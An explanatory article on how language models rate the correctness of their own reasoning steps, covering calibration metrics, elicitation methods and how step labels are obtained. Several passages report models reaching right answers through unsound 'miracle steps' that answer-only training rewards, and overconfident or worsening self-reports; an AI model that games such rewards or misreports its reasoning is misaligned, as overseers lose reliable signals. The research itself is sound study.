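# Language models grading their own reasoning steps

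## What does it mean for a model to grade its own reasoning steps?

A language model is a program that writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Models solve hard problems more often when they write out their working before they answer. Someone can then check the working line by line, and the model that wrote it can try to do the same. A user can prompt it to put a number beside each line for how likely that line is to be correct. Researchers use these numbers to steer the search for a solution, to decide when a model should go back and try again, and to train better models. All of these uses depend on correct lines tending to get higher numbers than incorrect ones.

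A *reasoning step* is one unit of a written solution, such as a line, a sentence or an equation, that a reader can judge right or wrong. The *chain* is the full sequence of steps that leads to an answer. In *self-evaluation*, a model judges text it wrote, either while writing it or afterwards in a fresh session.

The rest of this section uses an invented example. It resembles the problems in GSM8K, a widely used set of grade-school word problems that typically take two to eight steps, according to *Local Coherence or Global Validity?* (2025). A teacher buys 5 packs of 12 pens, gives 3 pens to each of 16 pupils, and splits the rest equally between 2 colleagues. How many pens does each colleague get? The answer is 6, but the model makes a mistake in the third step.

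| Step | What the model writes | Step confidence | Cumulative confidence | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 × 12 = 60 pens in all | 98% | 98% | yes |
| 2 | 16 × 3 = 48 pens for the pupils | 98% | 97% | yes |
| 3 | 60 − 48 = 22 pens left over | 96% | 96% | no, it is 12 |
| 4 | 22 ÷ 2 = 11 pens each | 97% | 96% | yes, given step 3 |

*Step confidence* is the stated probability that a single step is correct, and *cumulative confidence* is the stated probability that every step so far is correct. The *first error* is the earliest incorrect step in the chain. Here it is step 3, where the model subtracts incorrectly. The model could also have started from a false premise (10 pens to a pack) or applied a wrong rule (adding the 48 instead of subtracting it).

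A model's confidence ratings may hardly change when it makes an error. In *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (Theron, 2026), four open models (Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and the 14.7-billion-parameter Phi-4) rated each step as they wrote it. At the first error, their average step confidence was between 95.3% and 99.9%.

Percentages like these are *verbalized confidence*, a probability or a phrase that the model writes to express how certain it is. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) used ten phrases, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". A researcher with access to the model's internals can instead read the probability that the model assigns to a particular token. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, warn that one of these signals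 can be accurate in a model where the other is not, so a result about one does not carry over to the other.

An *external verifier* is anything other than the solving model that checks the work, such as a proof checker, a program, a person, or another model. A pocket calculator, for example, would have caught the error in step 3. A *process reward model* is a model trained to score reasoning steps. In *reinforcement learning from checkable answers*, a model attempts many problems, a program compares each final answer with the known one, and training makes the reasoning chains that ended in correct answers more likely.

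### Three questions behind one number

A percentage beside a reasoning step could be the estimated probability that the step is valid, that all the steps so far are valid, or that the chain will reach the right answer.

Step 4 in the table is a valid step in a chain that already contains an error. Half of 22 is 11, so a step confidence of 97% is fair, but a cumulative confidence of 96% is badly wrong because an earlier step is wrong. Theron's prompt requires both numbers, one for "THIS step, taken on its own" and one for "ALL steps so far". The judge that marked the chains had instructions not to count correct reasoning from an earlier wrong result as a new error.

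Other researchers avoid this difficulty by stopping at the first error. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) describes training labels that record only the position of the first wrong step, because the meaning of "correct" can be ambiguous after that. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) removed from their training data every step after the first one labelled incorrect.

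Grading a single step also requires a rule for what counts as an error. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026) collected model-written solutions to hard physics problems and counted a step as wrong if it committed to a false claim about the problem, about physics or mathematics, or about the solution's own earlier reasoning. Leaving out the proof of a plausible claim did not count as an error, and neither did trying an approach and dropping it. Annotators in the pilot study disagreed about this sort of exploration more than about anything else.

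Predicting whether a chain will reach the right answer is different from judging whether its steps so far are valid. In the example, the first two steps are valid, yet the chain ends in a wrong answer. A chain can also reach the right answer despite an invalid step. If the mistake in step 3 had been 60 − 48 = 13, sharing 13 pens between 2 colleagues would have given 6 each with one left over, and 6 is the right answer.

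Zhang and colleagues use "process reward model" for a model that judges whether the current step is correct, and *value model* for one that estimates the chance of reaching the right answer from that step. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* notes, however, that some authors call a value model a "process reward model". Prompts can also blur the distinction. One prompt in *When Confidence Rises Too Early* (2026) tells a model to output A if it is confident that a partial chain will lead to a correct answer, and B if the reasoning is flawed or likely to lead to a wrong one. The chain with 13 pens fits both descriptions, because its reasoning is flawed but likely to lead to the correct answer.

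The timing of the rating also matters. *CALIBER* (2026) separates confidence stated before any thinking, which can only be a forecast of whether the model will solve the problem, from confidence stated after the answer, which is a judgment of something already written. A forecast made halfway through a chain is based partly on the steps already written and partly on a guess about the rest.

### Calibration and discrimination

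Ratings can be good in two separate ways. *Calibration* is how closely stated confidence matches how often the rated steps are correct. For example, 70% of the steps that a calibrated model rates at 70% are correct. *Discrimination* is how well the ratings separate correct steps from incorrect ones. In *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*, Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2023) studied verbalized confidence in GPT-4 and four other models and treated calibration and discrimination as independent tests.

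The usual measure of calibration is the *expected calibration error*, or ECE. Sort the N ratings into M bins by size, say 0 to 10%, 10 to 20% and so on. For each bin, take the gap between the average confidence, conf, and the share of steps that are correct, acc. Then average the gaps, giving each bin a weight in proportion to the number of ratings in it:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

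Zero is perfect. The *Brier score* does without bins. It is the average squared distance between each rating p and the outcome y, where y is 1 for a correct step and 0 for an incorrect one:

$$\mathrm{BS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} (p_i - y_i)^2$$

A lower score is again better. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, proposed the score for rain forecasts at the US Weather Bureau. His version added the errors for "rain" and "no rain", so it ranged from 0 to 2 and was twice the modern score. He wanted a score that forecasters could not game. A forecaster who gives only 0% and 100%, without the skill to justify that certainty, scores worse than one who gives less extreme probabilities.

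The standard measure of discrimination is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the share of all possible pairs of one correct and one incorrect step in which the correct step has the higher rating. Ties count as half (*Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge*, 2026). Random ratings score about 0.5, and a perfect ranking scores 1.

Suppose a model gives each of ten reasoning steps a 95% chance of being correct, and eight of them are correct. All ten ratings fall into one bin, where average confidence is 95% and accuracy is 80%, so the calibration gap is 15 points. Pairing each correct step with each incorrect one gives 8 × 2 = 16 pairs. The two ratings in every pair are tied, so the AUROC is 0.5. The table compares these ratings with three alternatives for the same ten steps, using ten equal-width bins.

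| Ratings | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten steps 95% | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.5 |
| All ten steps 80% | 0 | 0.16 | 0.5 |
| Correct steps 99%, incorrect steps 97% | 0.19 | 0.19 | 1 |
| Correct steps 90%, incorrect steps 10% | 0.10 | 0.01 | 1 |

If eight of ten steps are correct, a model that rates every step at 80% has an expected calibration error (ECE) of zero, but its ratings don't show which two steps are wrong. Pavlovic (2025) gives the same example with animals in *Understanding Model Calibration*. If seven in ten pictures show a cat, a classifier that always answers "cat" with 70% confidence has a perfect ECE.

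Ratings of 99% for correct steps and 97% for wrong ones have the opposite fault. They rank the steps perfectly, and a rule that stopped the model at anything below 98% would catch both errors and raise no false alarms. But they are badly calibrated, since the steps rated 97% are never correct. AUROC doesn't measure this fault because it depends only on the order of the ratings. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) points out that any rescaling that keeps the order leaves AUROC unchanged. For the same reason, poor calibration is easier to repair than poor ranking. A researcher with enough labeled steps can learn that this model's "97%" means "wrong" and correct for it, but no rescaling can separate ten identical ratings.

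These measures also have weaknesses. ECE depends on the choice of bins, and Pavlovic warns that the value can change a great deal. In the table, putting the 97% and 99% ratings in separate bins raises it from 0.186 to 0.202. The Brier score is hard to interpret alone because it combines calibration and discrimination. Lower scores are better, yet a flat 95% rating, which cannot be used to find errors, scores 0.18, while the ratings of 99% and 97%, which can be used to find both errors, score 0.19.

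Developers rarely publish calibration results. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense looked through the public reports for nine recent models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Each report gave results on dozens of benchmarks, but none reported calibration, even for final answers.

### What step ratings are for

The simplest use of grading steps is to locate an error. An answer key shows that 11 pens is wrong, but not where the reasoning went wrong. Even capable models are much better at detecting that a solution contains an error than at locating it. Yeadon and colleagues gave eight models, ranging from Qwen3-32B to Fable 5, physics solutions together with the correct answers. On average, the models flagged 84% of the solutions that contained an error, but they identified the first wrong step in only 38%.

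A rating that drops at the right step could also stop an error from spreading. A controlling program could halt the model at step 3 and have it redo the subtraction before later steps use the 22. This could prevent many wrong answers. Theron's analysis covers problems that each model solved on some attempts and failed on others. Of the 2,017 chains that contained an error, 1,786 ended in a wrong answer.

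The other 231 chains still reached the right answer, so a check of final answers passes all of them. They make up about one in nine of the chains with right answers in that analysis. In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) sorted such cases by hand, taking them from a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained using final answers alone. Some were coincidences, like reducing 16/64 to 1/4 by crossing out the sixes. In others, the model got the sign of x wrong, but the question asked only for its absolute value. The "miracle steps" are sudden jumps from confused working to the correct result, and Mang and colleagues suspect that the model remembered the answers. When they made the model answer without working, the right answer was among its top 64 candidates for 83% of the problems with miracle steps, compared with 63% for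 the other types of case. Reinforcement learning from checkable answers rewards these chains as much as sound ones, so it can train the model to keep using the shortcut.

How often stronger models reach right answers through faulty reasoning depends on the questions and on what counts as a flaw. Mang and colleagues picked 32 questions on which every right answer they had from the small model was unsound. On those questions, 4 of 29 right answers from GPT-5 and 12 of 25 from o4-mini had faulty reasoning. Yeadon and colleagues did not select for unsound answers, and they used newer models (GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro). Of 237 solutions, 154 had the right answer, and 24 of those contained a false step. Most of the false steps were harmless because the model corrected them later, they concerned side remarks, or the answer did not depend on them.

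The argument for the answer itself failed in only two solutions. One of these problems asked whether putting a mute on a violin's bridge raises or lowers a certain resonance frequency. The model correctly answered "down", but argued from the amplitude of the resonance, a different quantity that also happens to fall. A high rating for "this chain will reach the right answer" would have been accurate, so only a rating of the steps themselves could have exposed the mistake.

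## How is a model made to put a number on a step?

A few lines added to a prompt could produce the percentages in the pens example. A model can write a confidence beside each step as it works, or rate the steps later in a separate session. A researcher can also read a probability from inside the model without having it write a number, or have the model redo the step and check whether the two versions agree. These methods differ in cost and in the access to the model they require, and they can give different numbers for the same step.

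### Ratings written during the solution

In *rating during generation*, the model writes its confidence in each step before starting the next. Xiong and colleagues use a simple version, a "multi-step" prompt that has the model break the problem into steps, rate its confidence in each, and finish with an answer and an overall confidence. The template puts a percentage for how likely "this step is correct" after each step's reasoning. Xiong and colleagues hoped that rating small pieces would help a model identify its weak points and so reduce overconfidence. They multiplied the step ratings to get a score for the whole chain.

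Theron's format puts the two ratings on separate lines after each step and labels the cumulative confidence "On-track". The method needs only one pass and works with any model that returns text, provided the model keeps to the layout. Theron's program checked 15,200 solutions for consecutive step numbers, both ratings and a properly marked final answer, and about one in eight failed. The pass rate ranged from 83% for Qwen2.5-7B to 93% for Llama-3.1-8B. If a model breaks the layout more often when its reasoning is poor, the usable ratings over-represent its better attempts.

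The ratings also become part of the text that the model continues from, so a written "96%" can affect the next step.

Ordinary running text lacks the numbered steps that show where ratings go in a template. In *Mind the Generation Process*, Han, Li and colleagues (2025) proposed three places to score the reasoning: at the end of a paragraph, at fixed intervals such as every 50 tokens, or wherever the model is unusually unsure of its next token. They trained models to estimate the chance of reaching a correct final answer from that point, so the score can't be used as a measure of confidence in the step itself.

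### Ratings from a fresh session

In *rating after the fact*, the researcher gives the finished text back to the same model in a separate session. Xiong and colleagues call their version "self-probing". They show the model a question and a possible answer, and ask it to reason briefly and then give a number for how likely the answer is to be correct. They based it on the observation that people often find mistakes more easily in others' work than in their own.

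Self-probing rates a whole answer. To rate one step, a researcher can show the model the question and the chain up to that step, and ask only about that step. Miao, Teh and Rainforth (2023) tried this with GPT-3.5 in *SelfCheck*, asking for "Correct", "Wrong" or "Not Sure" instead of a percentage. They averaged the share of correct solutions the model accepted and the share of incorrect ones it rejected, so guessing would score 50%. Checking step by step scored 57.2%, while asking about the whole solution at once scored 55.0% because the model called nearly everything correct.

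A fresh session requires an extra call for every step, and each call has to include the question and the earlier steps. But it works on any written solution, including old ones, and the rating can't influence the solution.

### Reading the probability of "True"

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) took the number from the model's token probabilities instead of having the model write one. Their prompt gives a question and a proposed answer, asks whether the answer is "(A) True" or "(B) False", and stops where the model has to choose. Before a model writes a token, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The researchers recorded the probability of the "True" option, an *option probability* that they called P(True).

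This method is a form of self-evaluation but not verbalized confidence, because the number never appears in the model's output. The output is "(A)" whether the probability of that answer is 51% or 99%. The method therefore needs access to token probabilities. Anyone who runs an open model has them, but users of a closed model get only what the provider returns.

The option probability also differs from the probability of the words in the step. Xiong and colleagues give the example "Chocolate milk comes from brown cows". Each word follows naturally from the last, so a model may give the sentence quite a high probability even though it is false.

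Kadavath and colleagues tested models of 800 million to 52 billion parameters on whole answers, including full worked solutions to GSM8K problems. Other researchers have since used option probabilities for single steps to guide a search for solutions. The details of the prompt mattered a great deal:

- Without worked examples in the prompt, P(True) was poorly calibrated and usually close to 50%.
- Adding examples helped mainly with calibration, and did less for separating right answers from wrong ones.
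- Showing the model five of its own attempts before asking about one of them helped clearly on short-answer questions, but less on code and GSM8K.

Most of these models had only learned to predict text. Kadavath and colleagues also looked briefly at models trained further to be helpful and harmless. The probabilities these models gave to the answer options on ordinary test questions looked badly calibrated, but flattening them all by one fixed amount largely corrected the calibration on three tests.

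The table uses invented outputs to show how the first three methods might rate step 3 of the pens example, where the model wrote 60 − 48 = 22.

| Method | What the model has in front of it | What comes back | What the researcher needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating during generation | The question and its own text so far | "Step confidence: 96%, On-track: 96%" | Text output |
| Rating after the fact | The question, steps 1 to 3 and a request to check step 3 | "60 − 48 is 12, so the step is wrong. Confidence: 4%" | Text output and an extra call |
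| Option probability | The question, steps 1 to 3 and a true-or-false question | 0.28 on "True" and 0.52 on "False", or 35% for "True" after dividing by their sum | Token probabilities and an extra call |

A fresh session could just as easily repeat the mistake and return 95%. It does better in this example partly because the model redoes the subtraction before giving a number, which the other two formats don't allow.

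### Doing the step again

Miao and colleagues suspected that models are better at producing a step than at judging one. Their method, SelfCheck, therefore has the model write the step a second time and compare the results. It uses four separate calls for each step:

1. The model reads the solution so far and states in one sentence what the step is trying to do.
2. It picks out the facts and earlier steps that the step relies on.
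3. It carries out the task using only those facts, without seeing the original step.
4. It compares the two versions and decides whether the new one supports the original, contradicts it or isn't directly related.

In the pens example, the first call might return "find how many pens are left", and the second would pick out the 60 and the 48. The third would produce 12, which contradicts the original 22. Step 4 would pass, because the method takes earlier steps as given.

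A formula turns the verdicts into one score *w* for the whole solution, where *c* is the number of contradictions and *u* the number of unrelated results:

$$w = \frac{2}{1 + e^{\,c + 0.3u}}$$

A solution with no failed checks scores 1. One contradiction lowers the score to 0.54, and two lower it to 0.24. A single unrelated result lowers it only to 0.85. Miao and colleagues set these weights by hand, so a score of 0.54 doesn't mean the solution has a 54% chance of being right.

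Miao and colleagues used the scores to choose between two solutions to the same problem. The choice matters only when exactly one of the two is correct, and then an ordinary vote can only pick at random. The table shows how often SelfCheck picked the correct one, calculated from the accuracies they report for 500 problems per set. MathQA and MATH contain harder problems than GSM8K, and MATH draws on competitions.

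| Problem set | GPT-3.5 checks its own work | GPT-4 checks its own work | GPT-3.5 checks GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 61% | 48% | 62% |
| MathQA | 70% | 74% | 76% |
| MATH | 59% | 67% | 55% |

The method usually beats a coin toss, but not by much. GPT-4's 48% on GSM8K is based on only about 41 problems. On the two easier sets, the weaker GPT-3.5 checked GPT-4's work at least as well as GPT-4 did. Miao and colleagues think this is because two different models are less likely to make the same mistake. But GPT-3.5 is an external verifier here, so the result doesn't show self-evaluation.

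It is less clear how much redoing the step helps. On 100 MathQA problems, the full method scored 66.7%, compared with 57.2% on the same measure for asking directly. Miao and colleagues also tried a version that still selected the relevant facts but then asked GPT-3.5 to look for three named types of error instead of redoing the step. That version scored 63.1%, or 64.2% with a worked example. Most of the gain therefore came from giving the model less to read and telling it what to look for. Redoing the step added only 2.5 to 3.6 points, a small difference on 100 problems.

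### Words, whole numbers and percentages

Written ratings also depend on the scale given in the prompt. The evidence comes from ratings of final answers and may not fully apply to ratings of steps.

Some prompts ask the model to express its confidence in words. In *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025) had models choose one of ten levels, from "Almost no chance (0–0.1)" to "Almost certain (0.9–1.0)". The ranges give each phrase a fixed meaning, so calibration can be measured. But models can favour a few verbal levels too. On trivia questions, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct chose one of two high levels, centred on 85% and 95%, more than 80% of the time.

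Models tend to give round numbers when asked for a percentage. Xiong and colleagues found in 2023 that most ratings were multiples of five between 80% and 100%, and newer models still behave this way. Dai and Wang (*Beyond 0–100*, 2026) collected ratings from six models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on general knowledge, grade-school mathematics and common misconceptions. Each model's three most common ratings made up between 78% and 92% of all its ratings. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a rating of 100 in 68% of cases, and its answer was right in 79% of those. A real model would therefore be more likely to write 95% or 100% beside the subtraction than the 96% in the example.

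This limits what a controlling program can do with the ratings. If nearly every step gets 95% or 100%, a rule for stopping the model has only one useful cut-off, and most pairs of steps are tied.

Dai and Wang also changed the range of the scale. On a scale from 0 to 73, between 71% and 83% of the ratings were still multiples of five. On a scale from 3 to 38, as many as 21% of Qwen3-30B's ratings fell clearly outside the permitted range. When the bottom of the scale was raised to 60, the ratings stayed near the top and became less useful for telling right answers from wrong ones. These patterns suggest that a written percentage partly reflects which numbers are common in text.

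The best scale starting at zero was 0–20. Dai and Wang measured how much of the available information about right and wrong answers the ratings captured, where 0 means none and 1 means all. Switching from 0–100 to 0–20 raised this measure from 0.92 to 0.95 for GPT-5.2 and from 0.82 to 0.89 for Llama 4 Maverick. The gains were modest but appeared in all seven models compared. The 0–20 scale has one point for every 5%, so it may lose few distinctions that the models were using. The 0–5 scale was worse than 0–100 for every model.

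A finer scale can help if training has taught the model to use it. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to state its confidence in four formats. On mathematics, the AUROC was 0.74 with the labels "low", "medium" and "high", 0.79 with whole numbers from 0 to 9, and 0.82 with probabilities. Allowing increments of 0.01 instead of 0.05 made no difference at first. After an extra stage of training that exposed the model to the full range of values, the finer increments cut the calibration error from 0.12 to 0.09.

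### Whether the model may reason first

Depending on the prompt, a model can rate a step immediately or reason first. Yoon and colleagues compared six reasoning models, which are trained to write a long chain of reasoning before answering, with ordinary models built on the same 32-billion-parameter bases. The reasoning models were better calibrated in 33 of 36 comparisons. Their calibration also improved steadily over the course of the chain, while the ordinary models showed no such trend.

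Telling a model to reason about its own confidence added little. The improvement came from more work on the problem, such as trying another approach or revisiting an earlier one. This suggests that when a model rates a step, "do the subtraction again" may be a more useful instruction than "consider how sure you are".

Theron's prompt requires the numbers immediately after each step, while self-probing asks for reasoning first, so a difference between their results could come from the timing or from the extra reasoning. The models in Theron's experiment gave nearly constant ratings. They may have missed their errors, or their token probabilities may have carried some uncertainty that the written percentages didn't show. Theron suggests checking this by rating the same steps in a fresh session and by reading the token probabilities, but tried neither.

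## How do we know whether a step was really correct?

A long run of 95% ratings is a fault only if many of the rated steps were wrong. To measure calibration or discrimination, a researcher therefore needs a label for each step that doesn't come from the ratings. Final answers can be checked against an answer key, but there is no such key for steps, because a problem can have many valid solutions and each divides into steps differently. Researchers have instead taken labels from paid readers, sampled continuations, programs and other language models. All of these sources produce some wrong labels, and these errors carry over into the calibration figures.

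### People reading every step

OpenAI released a widely used set of human step labels, PRM800K, in 2023. To build it, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, had a version of GPT-4 write solutions to MATH problems with one step per line. Paid labellers marked each step positive, neutral or negative. They saw the correct final answer but no worked solution, because a worked solution might have biased them towards one route. The training set contains about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions.

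Before the main phase, each labeller marked 30 test questions, and the researchers admitted those who agreed with the researchers' labels at least 75% of the time. An admitted labeller could therefore still have disagreed with them up to a quarter of the time. The researchers included more test questions during the main phase and removed labellers whose quality fell too far.

A step could also be labelled negative without being false. The instructions counted a step as negative if it was incorrect, was unreasonable in its context or included computations that a reader couldn't easily verify. *VersaPRM* (2025) similarly counts a step as bad if checking it would take extensive effort. A model that gives a true but hard-to-check step a 95% chance of being correct may therefore be right about the mathematics and still score worse on calibration.

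The choice of which solutions to label matters even more. To make the labels as useful as possible for training a reward model, Lightman and colleagues mostly showed labellers solutions that had a wrong final answer but a high score from their best reward model. Only 14% of the labelled solutions end in a right answer, and 73% of the labelled steps are correct. Suppose a model gets 95% of its steps right in ordinary use and gives every step a 95% chance of being correct. On a sample like this one, it would look overconfident by 22 points purely because the sample overrepresents its failures.

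### People marking the first error

*ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is a test set of 3,400 solutions by twelve Qwen and Llama models to problems ranging from GSM8K to mathematical olympiads. For each solution, annotators marked only the earliest wrong step or reported that there was none. All the annotators had doctoral-level expertise in mathematics, but they hesitated so much over the harder problems that Zheng and colleagues gave them reference solutions.

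Zheng and colleagues had three people read each solution. If they disagreed, a fourth and then a fifth joined until three gave the same verdict. Solutions that never got three matching verdicts were thrown out, and about 30% of solutions were discarded overall. Even among those kept, agreement depended heavily on difficulty. The first three readers agreed on 96% of the error-free GSM8K solutions, but on only 48% of the flawed solutions to olympiad-level problems from Omni-MATH. Dropping the disputed cases makes the remaining labels more reliable, but it probably also removes many of the errors that a model would find hardest to rate.

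By December 2025, ProcessBench had become too easy for one of its two uses, testing whether a model can detect that a solution contains an error. In *OPV*, Wu, Kong and colleagues (2025) scored several models by F1, which balances missed errors against false alarms and has a maximum of 100. Taking the majority verdict of eight attempts, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b scored 94 for detection and 80 for naming the exact step, and DeepSeek-R1-0528 scored 94 and 79. Wu and colleagues think detection is easy here because the solutions come from models that don't reason at length before answering, and such models make more elementary mistakes. On their own harder set, OPV-Bench, gpt-oss-120b scored 75 and 64.

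### Labels after the first error

Zheng and colleagues stop labeling at the first error, and in most of PRM800K the labels end at the first negative step. Other researchers label the rest of the chain, but their rules differ. *AutoPRM* (2024) counts every step after the first significant error as incorrect. The *VersaPRM* rubric allows a later step to be good, for example when it corrects an earlier mistake.

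The table applies each rule to the four steps of the pens example, where the model's step confidence averaged about 97%.

| Rule for later steps | Label for step 3 (60 − 48 = 22) | Label for step 4 (22 ÷ 2 = 11) | Labelled steps that are correct | Apparent overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | wrong | none | 2 of 3 | 31 points |
| Count them all as wrong | wrong | wrong | 2 of 4 | 47 points |
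| Judge each on what it started from | wrong | correct | 3 of 4 | 22 points |

The ratings are the same in every row, so a calibration figure is hard to interpret unless the researcher states the rule for marking steps correct. Counting every step after an error as wrong suits cumulative confidence, which should stay low once any step has failed. For step confidence, the researcher needs to either judge each step given what it started from or leave out the steps after the error.

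Counting later steps as wrong also concentrates the wrong labels near the ends of chains. Theron labelled steps this way for one analysis and then tested a rule that used only the step's number. Its AUROC was between 0.69 and 0.74 for the four models. A confidence rating that merely fell as a chain grew longer would therefore seem to detect errors. Theron removed this effect by comparing only steps at the same position.

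### Where an error starts and where it shows

Even the first error can be hard to locate. Suppose a £50 coat falls in price by 20% and then rises by 20%. A solution might contain the steps "the two changes are equal and opposite" and then "so the coat costs £50 again". Someone checking in order might accept the first step, work out that the price is £48, and reject the second, even though the first step already contained the mistake.

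Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied this gap in *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made*. Their method uses a language model to check whether each step follows from what came before and whether the next step can rely on it. If a step passes the first check but fails the second, the model splits that part of the chain into smaller pieces and checks again. It then shortlists about five suspect steps, rewrites each one, and checks whether the rewrite removes the inconsistency.

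They compared this with a method that only checks forwards. On the GSM8K part of ProcessBench, checking in both directions improved error location by 0 to 6 points for four models, including DeepSeek-V3.2 and Llama-3.3-70B. The gain was 8 to 15 points on medical reasoning in which the researchers had planted errors, but the two-way method also wrongly rejected sound chains more often there, by 2 to 11 points. The difference between the methods also depended on problem length. On a structured addition task with Llama-3.3-70B, the two-way method scored 98% on the smallest problems, against 99% for forward checking, and 57% on the largest, against 47%.

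Forward checking is therefore a reasonable way to label short arithmetic solutions, but it is riskier for long chains. A misplaced label makes a good rater appear wrong twice. If a model's confidence fell at the sentence about equal and opposite changes, but the label marked the next sentence, the drop would count as a false alarm and the next rating as a missed error.

### Letting a model finish the solution

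Human readers are expensive, so researchers often label steps by seeing where they lead. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) introduced this approach in *Math-Shepherd*. A model known as the completer continues the solution from a given step N times, and a program compares each final answer a with the correct answer a*. The result is a *rollout label*, which comes in a soft and a hard version:

$$y_{\text{soft}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}[a_j = a^*] \qquad\qquad y_{\text{hard}} = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if any } a_j = a^*\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

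The soft label is the share of continuations that reach the right answer. The hard label is 1 if at least one does. Wang, Li and colleagues used eight continuations per step for their training data.

Suppose the completer continues eight times from the false step 60 − 48 = 22. In six continuations it redoes the subtraction before dividing and reaches the correct answer, 6 pens. In the other two it halves 22 and reaches 11. The soft label is 6/8 = 0.75 and the hard label is 1, although the step is wrong. The opposite mistake happens on hard problems, where a correct step gets a label of 0 if the completer can't solve the rest of the problem. The label therefore depends on the completer as well as the step. *Athena* (2025) points out that a strong completer can reach the right answer after a wrong step, while a weak one can fail after a correct step.

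Wang, Li and colleagues checked their labels against 160 GSM8K steps that they had marked by hand. With a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model as the completer and four continuations, the hard labels were 86% accurate. Accuracy then fell as they added more continuations, because of false positives. A short calculation shows why. If each continuation from a wrong step has a chance q of reaching the right answer, the step gets a hard label of 1 with probability

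$$1 - (1 - q)^N$$

If q is 10%, close to the share of Theron's flawed chains that still ended in the right answer, the wrong step passes 34% of the time with four continuations, 57% with eight and 81% with sixteen. But using fewer continuations also makes correct steps more likely to fail. A correct step from which the completer succeeds 30% of the time would fail 24% of the time with four continuations, but only 6% with eight.

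The 86% figure comes from grade-school problems, and the method does much worse on harder ones. Zhang and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math reward models on labels from different sources and tested them on ProcessBench in January 2025. The table gives each model's F1 score for finding the first error.

| Source of training labels | Training samples | GSM8K | Omni-MATH | Average of four sets |
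|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 68.2 | 44.3 | 56.5 |
| A model judge (Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct) | 860,000 | 60.9 | 36.1 | 46.5 |
| Rollouts | 860,000 | 74.0 | 19.8 | 40.1 |

Rollout labels gave the best result on the easiest problems and the worst on the olympiad problems. PRM800K contains different solutions from the other two sets, so part of its lead may come from its solutions rather than its labels. The judge and the rollouts labelled the same solutions, so differences in the solutions don't affect that comparison. Zhang and colleagues kept only the solutions where the judge and the rollouts agreed on the location of the error, which left about 40% of the data.

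They attribute the weakness to the fact that a rollout measures the chance of future success, which is what a value model predicts. A soft label is a sensible way to score a rating that means "this chain will reach the right answer", at least if the completer is the model that gave the rating. Using it to score step confidence would penalize a model for correctly doubting a step that was easy to repair.

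This method also takes a lot of computation, since every step needs its own set of continuations. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) describes a faster search for the first error that starts in the middle of the chain. If any continuation from there reaches the right answer, the search moves to the second half, and otherwise to the first. A 16-step chain then needs about four rounds of continuations instead of 16. But the search can move to the wrong half if even one continuation happens to correct an earlier error.

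### Programs, chess engines and proof checkers

A program can check some claims without sampling or judgment, provided it can find them in the text. Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning*, trained models to analyse chess positions in a fixed format so that simple rules could pick out each claim. A program can then use the rules of chess to check whether a move captures a pawn, and compare the model's stated winning probability with the one from the chess engine Stockfish.

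These checks showed that a model's analysis can become less accurate even as its moves improve. When Kim and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with rewards for the chosen move but not for the analysis, the share of positions in which it found the best move rose from 21% to 53%, while the average error in its stated winning chances grew from 31 to 45 percentage points. Part of the reference used in these checks is itself an estimate, because Stockfish can't calculate the true value of most positions. Kim and colleagues therefore had it search more deeply on the test positions to get more precise figures.

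The simplest program for checking a step in mathematics recomputes the arithmetic. It would reject 60 − 48 = 22, but it would accept 60 + 48 = 108, a correct sum that doesn't belong in the solution. Gull, Safder and colleagues (2025) measured this limit in *EngTrace*, a set of engineering problems that they revised in October 2026. An expert confirmed 171 of 189 calculation errors that their program flagged. They also planted 60 errors that misstated a rule or formula without changing any number, and their automatic checks caught none of them.

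Proof checkers can test logic as well as arithmetic, but a person or program must first translate each step into a formal language. *LeanPRM* (2026) describes labels from Lean, a language in which a computer can verify proofs. One solution used the fact that x − y divides xᵐ − yᵐ, but the translation cited the matching theorem in a form that Lean's library didn't accept. Lean correctly rejected the translation, so the original step was labeled "incorrect" even though it was sound. The labels also mark the first step that lacks a justification, even if the step is true. ProcessBench counts a missing justification only when it affects the validity of the solution, so the two sets of labels can put the first error at different steps of the same solution.

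### Model judges with the answer in front of them

For ordinary written solutions, many researchers now ask a stronger language model to find the first error. In 2026, Theron used Claude Opus 5.5 for this, giving it the problem, a reference solution and the correct answer. He removed the confidence ratings from the reasoning chains so that they couldn't influence Claude's judgments.

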